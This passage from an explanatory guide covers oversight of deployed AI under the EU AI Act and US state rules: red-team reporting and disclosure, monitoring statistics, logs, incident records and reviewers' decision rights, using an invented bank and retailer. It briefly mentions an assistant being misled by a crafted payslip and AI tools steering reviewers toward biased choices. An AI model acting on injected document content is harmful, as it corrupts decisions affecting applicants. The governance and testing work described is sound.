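The provider may not have published much. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for information on 30 widely used agents. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. A paying customer may be able to get more under its contract.

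Some of what providers publish is too vague to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that promised testing by internal teams "supplemented by external experts" but gave no details of the process, the expertise required or the methods. The bank should ask which version the testers attacked, when, with what instructions and with which tools connected.

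The bank should also ask for permission to run its own tests, because a vendor's terms may forbid attacks on its service. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, got no reply and left those models out. Like access to logs, permission is worth negotiating before the bank signs the contract.

### Red-teaming for show

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) discusses the view that red-teaming is "security theater", meaning that it lets companies acknowledge a danger and point to something they are already doing about it. A company that chooses the threats, the testers and what to publish can easily arrange an exercise that finds nothing awkward. Repeating the exercise may not help if the company assembles the team the same way each time.

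Published reports often leave out what a reader needs to judge the testing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, which covered red-teaming and other methods. By its scoring, 13 reports gave no information about the testers' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the testers were selected or paid. Twelve described the testers' expertise, but only three described their background. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so testing that was poorly reported may still have been done well.

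Reporting standards would solve part of the problem. If every report had to state the hours worked and include the testers' instructions, readers would notice a two-hour exercise and could see which harms nobody had asked the testers to look for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard templates for reporting flaws, linked to an organisation's other test records.

But a dishonest company can report 90 hours of testing when it did nine, and a weak team can fill in a template honestly and still have tested poorly. Logs of the attempted attacks would make false reports easier to detect. To avoid weak testing, the bank has to choose better testers. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is meant to help buyers tell serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offers, which only try to make a model break its own rules.

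No international standard for red-team reports is finished yet. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for one, TS 42119-7, which would cover how to document and report findings for any type of AI system. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a planned document (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). According to ISO/IEC, a working group has drafted a companion document on text systems that use generative AI. ISO/IEC (2025) published a general standard on testing AI, TS 42119-2, in November 2025, but a bank that wants detailed instructions for testing its assistant will find OWASP's guide more useful.

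### Who should see unfixed weaknesses

A good red-team report is also a set of instructions for attacking the system. If the bank circulates it widely, someone may use those instructions before the fix is ready. But the executive who accepts the risk may not understand it if only the security team sees the report.

The bank can split the report into a summary and a restricted annex. The summary should include the version, scope, testers, effort, every finding with its severity and possible consequences, the state of each fix, and any accepted risks. The annex holds the attack texts, steps to reproduce each finding, and relevant logs. Each finding should have the same number in both, so that an assessor with access to the annex can check the summary for omissions or understatement.

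*Audit Cards* suggests redaction as a simple way to protect sensitive details. Feffer and colleagues similarly cut the dangerous steps from the examples they printed. They keep the full set of attacks private but offer it on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers.

The people who fix and retest the assistant need the annex, and the vendor needs the parts about its product. Other deployers may have the same weakness, which is why *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends coordinated disclosure, with a central body that passes reports of flaws to everyone affected. Loan officers need to know that a payslip can mislead the assistant and what to check until the bank fixes the weakness, but they don't need the attack texts. "One high-severity finding remains open" would be too vague for them and for the executive who has to sign.

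The summary should describe serious findings plainly, even though a written list of known weaknesses can be used against the bank in a lawsuit. That risk gives deployers a reason to test less or write less down. But if the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply to the assistant, a serious finding may require the bank to suspend the assistant and report the risk, rather than wait to fix the problem in the next release.

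## Monitoring plans, logs and incident records

Edge-case tests and red-teaming show how one release behaved on the test dates. After launch, the vendor may update the system, the pool of loan applicants may change, and staff may find shortcuts. The monitoring plan sets out how the deployer will detect such changes, in more detail than a promise to "monitor performance regularly". For each measure, it states what staff count, how often they check it, what threshold requires action, who must act, and what they must do.

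### The deployer's monitoring and the provider's

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer monitors one system in its own work. Under Article 72, the provider must have a documented system for collecting and analysing data on its product's performance throughout the product's lifetime, to check whether it still complies with the Act. A provider might see its credit-scoring system performing worse at six banks at once, which no single bank could see. But it won't know that officers at one bank have stopped reading the warnings that the system gives.

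Each side therefore needs information from the other. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and the European Commission's text of Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither article specifies what the deployer should send or how often, so the contract should. The bank could send monthly error counts for each version, examples of confirmed failures, and notice of changes to its own set-up. The bank needs the provider to report faults at other customers, planned updates and revised instructions.

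According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to do so. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the change lets providers tailor monitoring more flexibly to their organisation, and the template now due in September 2027 is voluntary. A bank with five vendors may therefore have to deal with five kinds of plan. It may not see any of them unless it asks, because each plan is part of the provider's technical documentation.

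### What to measure

The table uses the invented bank's credit score. No law prescribes these measures.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More applicants have short account histories, or a field suddenly arrives empty | The same kind of applicant has become less likely to repay |
| Outputs | Refusals jump the day after an update | Some scores rise wrongly while others fall, so the average stays the same |
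| Errors confirmed later | Borrowers default more often than the score predicted | Anything recent, and everyone the bank refused |
| Staff overrides | Officers keep reversing refusals of self-employed people | Mistakes that officers don't notice |
| Complaints | Harm that nobody thought to measure | People who don't know that software scored them |
| Outcomes by group | The score gets worse for recent immigrants while the average holds steady | Groups that are very small or that the bank can't identify |

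Inputs and outputs are available immediately, so they are useful for early warnings. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs from "concept drift", in which the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome changes. For example, if a large local employer is about to close, its staff have become riskier borrowers, but they look as creditworthy on paper as they did last year, so no check on their application forms will show the change.

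Confirmed errors are the most direct evidence, but they become available late. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that methods based on them suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give a lending example in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. If a lender approves 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over 12 months, it should expect five defaults, but it has to wait a year to count them. Eight defaults would then be only weak evidence that the score was inaccurate, because eight or more would occur about one time in eight with an accurate score.

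If officers overrule the score half as often as they did last year, the score may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking it. The bank can find out which by having someone review a sample of decisions without seeing the score.

People complain only if they know they can and think it is worth the trouble. Complaints are still worth counting by type, since five similar ones in a month may reveal a fault that no other measure covers.

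The deployer needs sensitive data to compare outcomes by ethnic origin or health. The 2026 amendments allow its use only if other data, such as anonymised data, would not be adequate. The deployer must restrict and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must not give other parties access to the data, so a retailer could send its vendor a table of results by ethnic group but not the applicants' records.

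### Outcomes that nobody sees

Waiting longer doesn't show how people the system turned away would have done. Suppose a retailer's ranking tool starts putting everyone with a career break at the bottom of the list, so none of them are hired. The people the retailer does hire perform as well as ever, so its figures look fine. The measured error rate might even fall, because it no longer includes any bad hires from the excluded group.

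The retailer can have recruiters assess a random sample of low-ranked applicants without seeing the ranking. If they assess 30 and find nobody suitable, the true share of suitable people is probably below 9.5%. If the tool has rejected 900 people, up to about 85 of them could still be suitable. The review also measures only recruiters' opinions of the applicants, which may differ from how they would have performed in the job.

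The retailer would have to hire some of them to find out. A bank could approve a few randomly chosen applicants just below its cut-off and see whether they repay. This gives the best evidence, but it costs money, and the bank shouldn't lend to people who can't afford the loan. The bank could also check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, if data-protection law allows, but those who found a loan elsewhere were probably better risks than those who didn't.

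At the hospital with the surgical risk score, a correct warning looks like a false alarm when it prompts doctors to take extra care and the patient recovers. If the hospital then raises the threshold to reduce these apparent false alarms, it may remove warnings that were helping patients.

None of these methods fully solves the problem, so a monitoring plan should at least state whose outcomes the deployer will never see. Otherwise, readers may assume that a figure such as "2% errors" covers those people.

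### A measure of drift

Banks often deal with the delay in outcomes by checking whether current applicants still resemble those on whom the vendor developed the score. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides a characteristic such as income into bands and compares each band's share of applicants then and now:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the band's original share, pᵢ is its current share, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. The index is zero if the shares haven't changed. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and a value above 0.25 means it has shifted. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) traces this rule to a 2006 work by Siddiqi.

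Suppose the shares of applicants with low, middle and high incomes were 20%, 50% and 30%, and are now 30%, 50% and 20%. The index is 0.1 × ln(1.5) + 0 + (−0.1) × ln(0.667), or about 0.08. Under the rule, this counts as stable, although the share of low-income applicants has risen by half.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small band can also dominate the index and cause false alarms. For instance, a band that grows from 0.01% to 2% of applicants adds more than 0.1 to the index by itself. If the band was originally empty, the index cannot be calculated, because the formula would divide by zero.

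The index also depends on the number of applicants. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of roughly (number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of current applicants). With ten bands and 90 applicants, that is 0.1, so a small branch that applied the usual thresholds would repeatedly investigate random variation. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but with large samples, formal tests flag differences too small to matter.

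They also point out that the index can't distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how the bank measures them. For example, if a new lender checked everybody's credit file for marketing, each file would gain an enquiry, and a score that counts enquiries would rate everyone as riskier than before. The index also can't show whether the score has become less accurate, so a high value is a reason to investigate rather than to switch the score off.

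### How long an alarm takes

The bank's other system, the assistant that reads payslips, is easier to monitor because an officer can check its work the same day. Suppose officers re-read 500 payslips a month and normally find that the assistant has misread the income on ten of them (2%). The plan sets an alarm at 20 errors in a month.

If the error rate doubled to 4%, this alarm would have about a 53% chance of going off each month. The average count would be 20 errors (4% of 500), which is just enough to trigger the alarm, but the count would be lower in almost half of all months. The alarm would take about two months to go off on average (1 ÷ 0.53), and there would be a 10% chance that it had not gone off after three months.

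The table compares this threshold with a lower one. The figures assume that errors are independent and that officers notice all of them.

| True error rate | Alarm at 20 errors | Alarm at 17 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | One false alarm in about 27 years | One false alarm in about three years |
| 3% | Average delay of eight months | Average delay of three months |
| 4% | Average delay of two months | Average delay of just over one month |
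| 6% | Almost always in the first month | Almost always in the first month |

The lower threshold looks better here, because noticing a 3% error rate five months sooner is worth one false alarm every three years. The answer changes if the bank has many alarms. With 20 independent measures set like the one at 17, about 40% of months would bring at least one false alarm, and staff would soon start to ignore them. The bank could shorten the delay without adding false alarms by checking more payslips or by using a running total such as a CUSUM chart, which adds up small excesses over several months.

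An alarm on the overall error rate can be very slow to detect a problem in a small group. Suppose 15 of the 500 payslips are foreign, and after an update the assistant misreads one in five of those. This adds only about three errors a month to the total, so the alarm at 20 would take more than two years on average to go off. A separate alarm at three errors among the 15 foreign payslips would have a 60% chance of going off each month, with false alarms no more frequent than the main one's. The slices from the edge-case tests are natural candidates for separate alarms.

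An error count gives every error the same weight, but misreading an income of €3,000 as €30,000 can do far more damage than misreading it as €3,010. The monitoring plan should therefore list the errors that require action after a single case.

The plan should state how quickly staff would notice a given change, because a board can learn very little from a threshold alone about how well the alarm protects people. For example, the plan could state, "If the error rate doubles, we expect an alarm within two months on average, and within four months with 95% probability." The bank can then decide whether that is fast enough. With 900 applications a month, a doubled error rate means about 18 extra misread incomes every month until someone acts. The credit score predicts defaults in the first year, so the bank must allow up to another year for the outcomes to be known.

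Before setting a threshold, the bank needs to find the normal rate, which it can take from its test record, and decide how much worse is too much. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, which avoids alarms about real but harmless changes.

### What a log must hold

Most of these measures depend on logs, and so does any attempt to explain a single decision later. To reconstruct why the bank refused a particular applicant, someone would need:

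- the case number and the time of each event;
- the version of the system, its settings and the cut-off that applied;
- the input values as the system received them;
- the output, with any reasons, warnings or error messages;
- who saw the output, what they did and what the bank finally decided.

The log needs to include the input values because they can differ from the original document. If the assistant passed €300 instead of €3,000 to the credit score calculation, the genuine payslip in the loan file wouldn't show the error. The assistant's log also needs to include the prompt, the documents it read, and each tool it used with the result.

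The log has to contain the original output, because running the case again may not reproduce it. The vendor may have retired the version, and a language model can give a different answer to the same question. The log should also be hard to alter without anyone noticing, and Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks. A simple test of the log is to pick an old refusal and ask someone who had no part in it to explain it from the log.

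The AI Act's six-month minimum is too short for the credit score's logs, because the bank couldn't match scores with defaults that happen in month ten. The bank needs to keep at least the score, the version and the case number for longer than the one-year outcome period.

The GDPR, by contrast, limits record-keeping. Under its data minimisation principle, an organisation may process only the personal data that its purpose requires. Its storage limitation principle bars the organisation from keeping those data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. A full log of the assistant's work contains payslips, addresses and perhaps details of an illness that an applicant mentioned in an email. The bank can reduce this conflict by splitting the log. It could keep the input values, score and decision under a case number, store names separately, refer to the payslip in the loan file instead of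 copying it, and delete the free text earlier. Each part then needs its own retention period and a written reason for it.

This works only if the original is kept unchanged. If the loan system overwrites an old payslip when the applicant uploads a new one, the reference leads to the wrong document. Removing names doesn't make a log anonymous, since times and details may be enough to identify someone.

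### When the provider holds the logs

If the system runs on the vendor's servers, the contract should specify which events the vendor logs, how long it keeps the logs, how quickly and in what format it provides them, and what happens to them when the contract ends. The deployer should request the log of one real decision soon after launch, to check before any complaint arises that the vendor can provide it quickly and in a readable format.

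If a vendor refuses, the bank can still save what its own software sends to the vendor and what comes back, with the times and any version number the vendor supplies. These records cover most of the list above, but they don't include what happened inside the vendor's system. The bank can't collect them when staff use a chat assistant through their own accounts, and it may not know which tool they used.

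Several systems may also contribute to one decision. In the earlier hospital example, the risk score feeds ward alarms from another vendor. Someone investigating a missed deterioration would need logs from both systems, with a common patient identifier and synchronized clocks. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) identifies such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring.

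### Incident records

An incident record describes an event in which a system caused harm, nearly did so or behaved unexpectedly, and how people responded. Incident records should cover much more than the events a deployer must report by law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions. A deployer should therefore open an incident record for a monitoring alarm, even if the alarm later proves false.

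A "serious incident", which triggers reporting, is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the draft guidance, the third item would make only large-scale, significant interference with rights reportable. Its examples include a hiring system that excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity, and a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Elsewhere, the draft gives a single loan refused because of a wrong score as an example of indirect harm. That refusal alone would probably not be reportable, but the bank can't know it is isolated until it has looked for other cases.

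Suppose a recruiter at the retailer notices that the ranking tool has stopped shortlisting women. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First noticed | 9 May 2028, 10.20, by a recruiter: no women among the last 60 people shortlisted for warehouse jobs |
| System | Version 7.3, live since 2 May; settings unchanged |
| People affected | 210 women who applied since 2 May; names in a restricted file |
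| Immediate action | Tool suspended at 11.05; recruiters rank by hand; logs copied and automatic deletion stopped at 11.30 |
| Notifications | Provider at 12.10; distributor and market surveillance authority at 14.00 |
| Cause | Unknown on 9 May; on 19 May the vendor traced it to the update |
| Remedy | Recruiters re-read all 210 applications by 26 May and invited 31 women to interview |
| Follow-up | New test slice and a weekly count of shortlisted applicants by gender |

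The retailer kept "unknown" in the entry for the cause and added the later finding next to it. If it had overwritten "unknown", a reader could think that staff knew the cause on 9 May, ten days before they learned it.

### Whom to tell, and when

Under the draft guidance, the deployer has 24 hours to inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, it counts as unreachable under the draft, and the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties.

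Those duties have their own deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the full report is due as soon as the provider establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. An incomplete first report is acceptable if a complete one follows. These periods run from the moment of awareness, so the time in the first row of the record matters.

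Some incidents are reported under other rules. If the surgical risk score is a medical device, Article 73 reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and a patient's death is reported under the medical device rules. The draft guidance gives banks a similar exception where EU financial rules already require them to report technical failures. A deployer should work out which authorities it would report to before an incident occurs and put their contact details in the monitoring plan.

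Until the provider has told the authorities about an incident, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. A deployer that has taken over the provider's duties should expect the same restriction, and other deployers would be wise to follow it too. Switching the tool off is normally safe, but letting the vendor install a fix within the hour may destroy evidence, so the retailer in the example was right to copy the logs first.

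### How well organisations monitor

There is little hard evidence on how well deployers monitor their systems or keep logs and incident records. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure describes products and doesn't measure how many hospitals monitor the tools they use, whether or not the vendor had a plan.

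*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by the consultant Sharma for the privacy association IAPP, draws on readiness assessments of about a dozen organisations. Most medium-sized companies had retention policies, he writes, but often couldn't prove that the policies covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. When he asked for the escalation path, the suspension threshold or an incident template, "the room often goes quiet". This is one person's experience, and he has a reason to find gaps because he sells such assessments, but a deployer can easily check whether it has the items he asked for.

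The NIST report draws on a wider range of people. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and large-scale effects on society. It collects opinions and is mainly about generative AI, so it can't show how many organisations monitor badly.

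Still, the difficulties it describes are basic. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review. They lacked reliable correct answers to judge outputs against, and weren't sure where to report a model's misbehaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Some said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had detected an anomaly. A deployer can fix that last problem without new research by listing the person responsible and the action to take next to each threshold.

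## Records of decision rights

A decision right is the authority of a named role to approve, change, overrule, suspend or restart a system. The record shows who has that authority, when they may use it, and whether they have used it. An employee assigned to an alarm threshold can do little if she needs someone else's permission to switch the system off.

Suppose a hospital's surgical risk score starts rating every patient as low-risk at 3 a.m. The head of surgery is responsible and will have to explain any deaths, but she is asleep. A statistician in the research department has the expertise to work out what went wrong but no authority over the wards. The night IT technician can turn the score off with his login, but nobody has told him he may. The anaesthetist on duty needs the right to suspend the score, but the hospital's organisation chart won't show whether she has it.

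When Sharma asks about human oversight, companies often point to that chart. He would rather see a named reviewer, the decisions she is authorized to make, the conditions under which she should intervene, the person she escalates to, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

### Seven rights to record

The table covers the invented bank's credit score. The choice of rights and the time limits are judgements, and another deployer might reasonably choose differently.

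| Right | Holder | Deputy | Trigger | Time limit | Proof of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve launch | Chief risk officer | Chief executive | Tests and impact assessment are complete | Approval lapses after 90 days without a launch | Signed approval naming release 4.2 |
| Change settings or version | Credit-model manager | Senior credit analyst | Vendor's update notice, or a request to move the cut-off | Ten working days | Old and new settings, with the repeated tests |
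| Accept a known risk | Head of consumer lending | Chief risk officer | A weakness remains after a retest | Acceptance lasts six months at most | Signed entry naming the weakness |
| Overrule one output | Officer handling the application | Another officer | The file shows income or debts the score missed | Before the applicant hears the decision | Log entry with the score, decision and reason |
| Suspend | Duty manager | Any loan officer, after 15 minutes without an answer | A serious alarm or suspected harm | One hour | Time of switch-off; a drill every six months |
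| Restart | Chief risk officer | Chief executive | Someone has found the cause and retested the fix | None | Signed restart with the retest results |
| Answer an appeal | Senior officer who did not make the decision | Senior officer from another team | A refused applicant asks for a review | 30 days | Review notes and the reply |

Each time limit needs a default action for when it runs out. If nobody approves a new release within ten working days, the bank keeps the old one. If nobody responds to a serious alarm within an hour, the software stops scoring. Without these defaults, faulty software could keep scoring because a manager was on holiday and didn't answer her email.

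At the bank, suspending the score is deliberately easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary hour without the score creates only a small backlog. Switching off the surgical score at the hospital carries more risk because the ward alarms depend on it. The anaesthetist's right to suspend it is useful only if the hospital has a fallback, such as putting every patient on the tighter alarm thresholds until the score is running again.

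The bank may go years without suspending the score, so a drill may be the only proof that the right to suspend it works in practice. In the drill, someone asks the duty manager on an ordinary evening to switch the score off and times how long it takes. This may reveal problems such as an expired password.

The bank also has to avoid giving one person too many of these rights. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how the EU's code for general-purpose AI divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code addresses model providers managing very large-scale risks, so a bank would be using this division voluntarily and adapting it.

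In the bank's version, the board could oversee risk by deciding how much the bank will tolerate. The head of consumer lending would own the credit score's risks and manage them day to day, while the risk team supported her and monitored the results. Internal audit would provide assurance by checking whether the others were doing their jobs. The chief risk officer approves launches and restarts because the head of consumer lending is judged on how much the bank lends, which gives her a reason to accept risks that fall on applicants. In a company of 12 people, someone may have to take two of the four roles, but nobody should audit their own decisions.

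The code also requires providers to give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A deployer should do the same, because a reviewer with all the rights in the table can still lack the time to use them.

### What the laws ask of a reviewer

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per case, although "support" could reasonably include enough time.

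Whether California's rules on automated decisions apply depends on human involvement. The state approved the regulations on 22 September 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. The duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*). They apply to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

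Even then, the rules cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". The regulation, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), counts a human as involved only if the reviewer meets all three parts of a test:

- she knows how to interpret and use the output;
- she reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
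- she has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a reviewer fails any part of the test, the business must give people a notice and must generally offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including one for some hiring tools. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, whoever hears the appeal must also understand the output, analyse it and have the authority to change the decision. A business has a strong incentive to claim that its ordinary reviewers pass the test, and it needs records to support that claim.

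Colorado requires "meaningful human review" when someone appeals an adverse decision. The quality of the original review matters too, because the law applies only if the system's output materially influenced that decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article in a hiring newsletter, reports that the state's attorney general adopted rules on material influence on 19 November 2026. If a tool scores or ranks an applicant and a recruiter sees the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had, and whether she had the authority to disagree.

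Business groups had objected to an October draft that applied the presumption when the decision was consistent with the tool's output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But a rejected applicant can't know what the recruiter read, while the employer can easily record it, so it seems fair to expect the employer to provide the evidence.

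An earlier draft, which the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August and later replaced, listed what a record of human review should contain:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence available, including anything the applicant sent;
- what the reviewer could find out about the system's intended use, limits, inputs and main factors;
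- whether she approved, modified or overrode the output, with written reasons.

The list was only a draft, but it is still a good template for the bank's appeal notes.

### Forty seconds a case

Suppose the bank's loan officers have full authority to depart from the credit score but only 40 seconds for each application. The bank asks three experienced officers to work without time pressure and finds that they need about six minutes per application to read the form, account history and payslip. At 900 applications a month, careful review would take 90 hours, but the bank has allowed ten.

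An officer in this position knows how to interpret the score and may change the decision, but she can't analyse the other relevant information in 40 seconds, so she would fail the second part of California's test. In Colorado, the bank would struggle to rebut the presumption that the score influenced her. If she were answering an appeal there, she couldn't properly consider the primary evidence. The EU's wording leaves more room for argument. The bank could say she has the training and authority the Act requires, and a regulator could reply that she lacks support.

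Forty seconds would be enough if the reviewer only had to confirm that the applicant had held an account for 12 months. The record should therefore state what the reviewer has to read, how long that takes, and how long she gets. If the bank can't find another 80 hours a month, it could let the software approve the clearest cases alone and have officers read every proposed refusal in full. Reading 300 proposed refusals would take 30 hours. The bank would then need a new intended-use statement, because it could no longer claim that an officer makes every decision.

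### A reviewer who pays for disagreeing

Another officer has all the time she needs, but the bank ranks officers by how often their decisions match the score. If a borrower defaults after she overruled a refusal, her manager asks her to explain, but nobody asks if she followed the score, so it is safest for her to agree with it even when she thinks it is wrong.

A reviewer who has the authority to change a decision, but loses a bonus if she uses it, would probably pass California's test because the test requires only that authority. A regulator might still doubt the authority's value. Under Colorado's August draft, a reviewer lacked meaningful authority if upper management steered her decisions or left her exposed to retaliation.

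The bank can penalize overrides without meaning to. If agreeing takes one click and overruling takes a 200-word explanation, busy officers will overrule less often. The bank could require a single sentence for each override and for a random sample of agreements, so that agreeing sometimes takes work too.

A statement that officers "may depart from the score at any time" wouldn't show any of this. The bank should file its officers' targets and appraisal criteria with their decision rights, and check what happened to the officers who overruled the score most often last year.

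### Whether reviewers notice bad advice

Even reviewers with enough time and no fear of punishment can help only if they can tell good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They first measured the effort and trustworthiness of 500 people in a laboratory, using a work task and a game in which players had to trust one another, and then trained two AI systems on the results. One was designed only for accuracy and favoured men and Germans, while the other was designed to be fair with respect to gender and nationality.

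The researchers then asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to, with or without AI advice. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. The discriminatory system shifted their choices against women and Italians, and human oversight didn't prevent this. The fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected their choices.

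The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, wrote in an earlier account that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The two accounts are compatible if people followed the advice only occasionally, but often enough to shift the overall results. The study is better evidence that reviewers fail to distinguish fair advice from unfair advice than that they simply obey AI.

In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This is a good reason to give reviewers specific triggers. A loan officer gets much more help from "check for income or debts the score missed" than from "use your judgement".

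HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington laboratory experiment on hiring. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI advice, then with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias. Participants' choices mirrored that bias.

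The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the AI's selection. This probably made them more willing to defer than if it had recommended someone plainly unsuitable. But real shortlists also contain many candidates who are nearly equal, and no single choice between them looks wrong. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time can't tell that the same group is passed over in nearly every close decision.

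Someone has to count the results across hundreds of decisions, and that person needs the right to suspend the tool or a quick way to reach someone who has that right. Overruling individual outputs won't solve a problem that can't be seen in individual cases. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organisations should stop relying on individual reviewers alone and monitor the combined results of people and AI.

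### Override rates and seeded cases

The override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, doesn't prove that oversight works. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, that rate would have been about the same for the fair system as for the discriminatory one, so a deployer couldn't have used it to tell which system the professionals were using.

The rate depends on three things: the share of outputs that are wrong (e), the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch (d), and the share of correct outputs that they mistakenly reject (f):

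override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The bank's officers departed from the score in eight of 1,000 applications last quarter. Very different situations could produce that figure:

| Wrong scores | Share of wrong scores caught | Share of correct scores rejected | Overrides per 1,000 | Wrong scores that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0% | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 8% | 0% | 8 | 92 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.9% | 8 | 100 |

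The first row describes an accurate score and attentive officers. In the second, the officers miss almost all of the score's errors, and in the third, they overrule the score only when it is right. A high override rate is ambiguous too. It could come from careful officers correcting a poor score or from prejudiced officers rejecting a good one. Colorado's August draft treated a full reversal on appeal as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer was able to disagree, but she may still have been wrong.

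The bank can measure the catch rate directly with seeded cases, which are applications whose scores it knows are wrong. It mixes 40 of them into the quarter's work without telling officers which they are. If the officers catch 32, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 90%. If they catch only three, the rate is 7.5%, with an interval of about 3% to 20%. So 40 cases are enough to distinguish the first row of the table from the second.

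The result also gives a rough estimate of how many of the real scores were wrong. If officers catch 80% of errors and correctly overruled eight real scores, there were probably about 10 errors (8 ÷ 0.8). If they catch 7.5%, there were probably about 107. The bank has to check that all eight overrides were correct before making this calculation. Both estimates are uncertain because they are based on only eight overrides.

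The estimate assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to notice as real ones. A tester who needs 40 wrong scores in a hurry will probably invent glaring ones, such as a very poor credit rating for a doctor with no debts. It's better to copy errors that the bank has already confirmed, such as recent immigrants wrongly marked as high-risk, and to use wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. Adding old cases with scores known to be right would show how often officers reject correct scores.

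The bank should put false scores only on invented applicants or closed cases, because a false score on a live application could lead it to refuse someone a loan. Its software should stop any resulting decision from reaching a customer. The bank also has to leave these seeded cases out of its monitoring figures, or they will make the score look worse than it is.

Officers should know that seeded cases exist. Knowing this may make them pay more attention, which is welcome if the bank seeds cases all year. If it seeds them only in March, the result may overstate how attentive officers are during the rest of the year.

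Dividing 40 seeded cases among five officers gives each officer only eight. An officer who catches all eight could still be missing nearly a third of errors, so the results are too weak to rank individuals. Punishing officers for a missed case would also give them a reason to overrule anything that looked suspicious.

### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent can act before anyone has seen what it plans to do, whereas a credit score has no effect until someone uses it. The bank's assistant already reads accounts and enters incomes in loan applications. Its decision rights therefore have to cover both what it may do alone and what staff may do about its actions.

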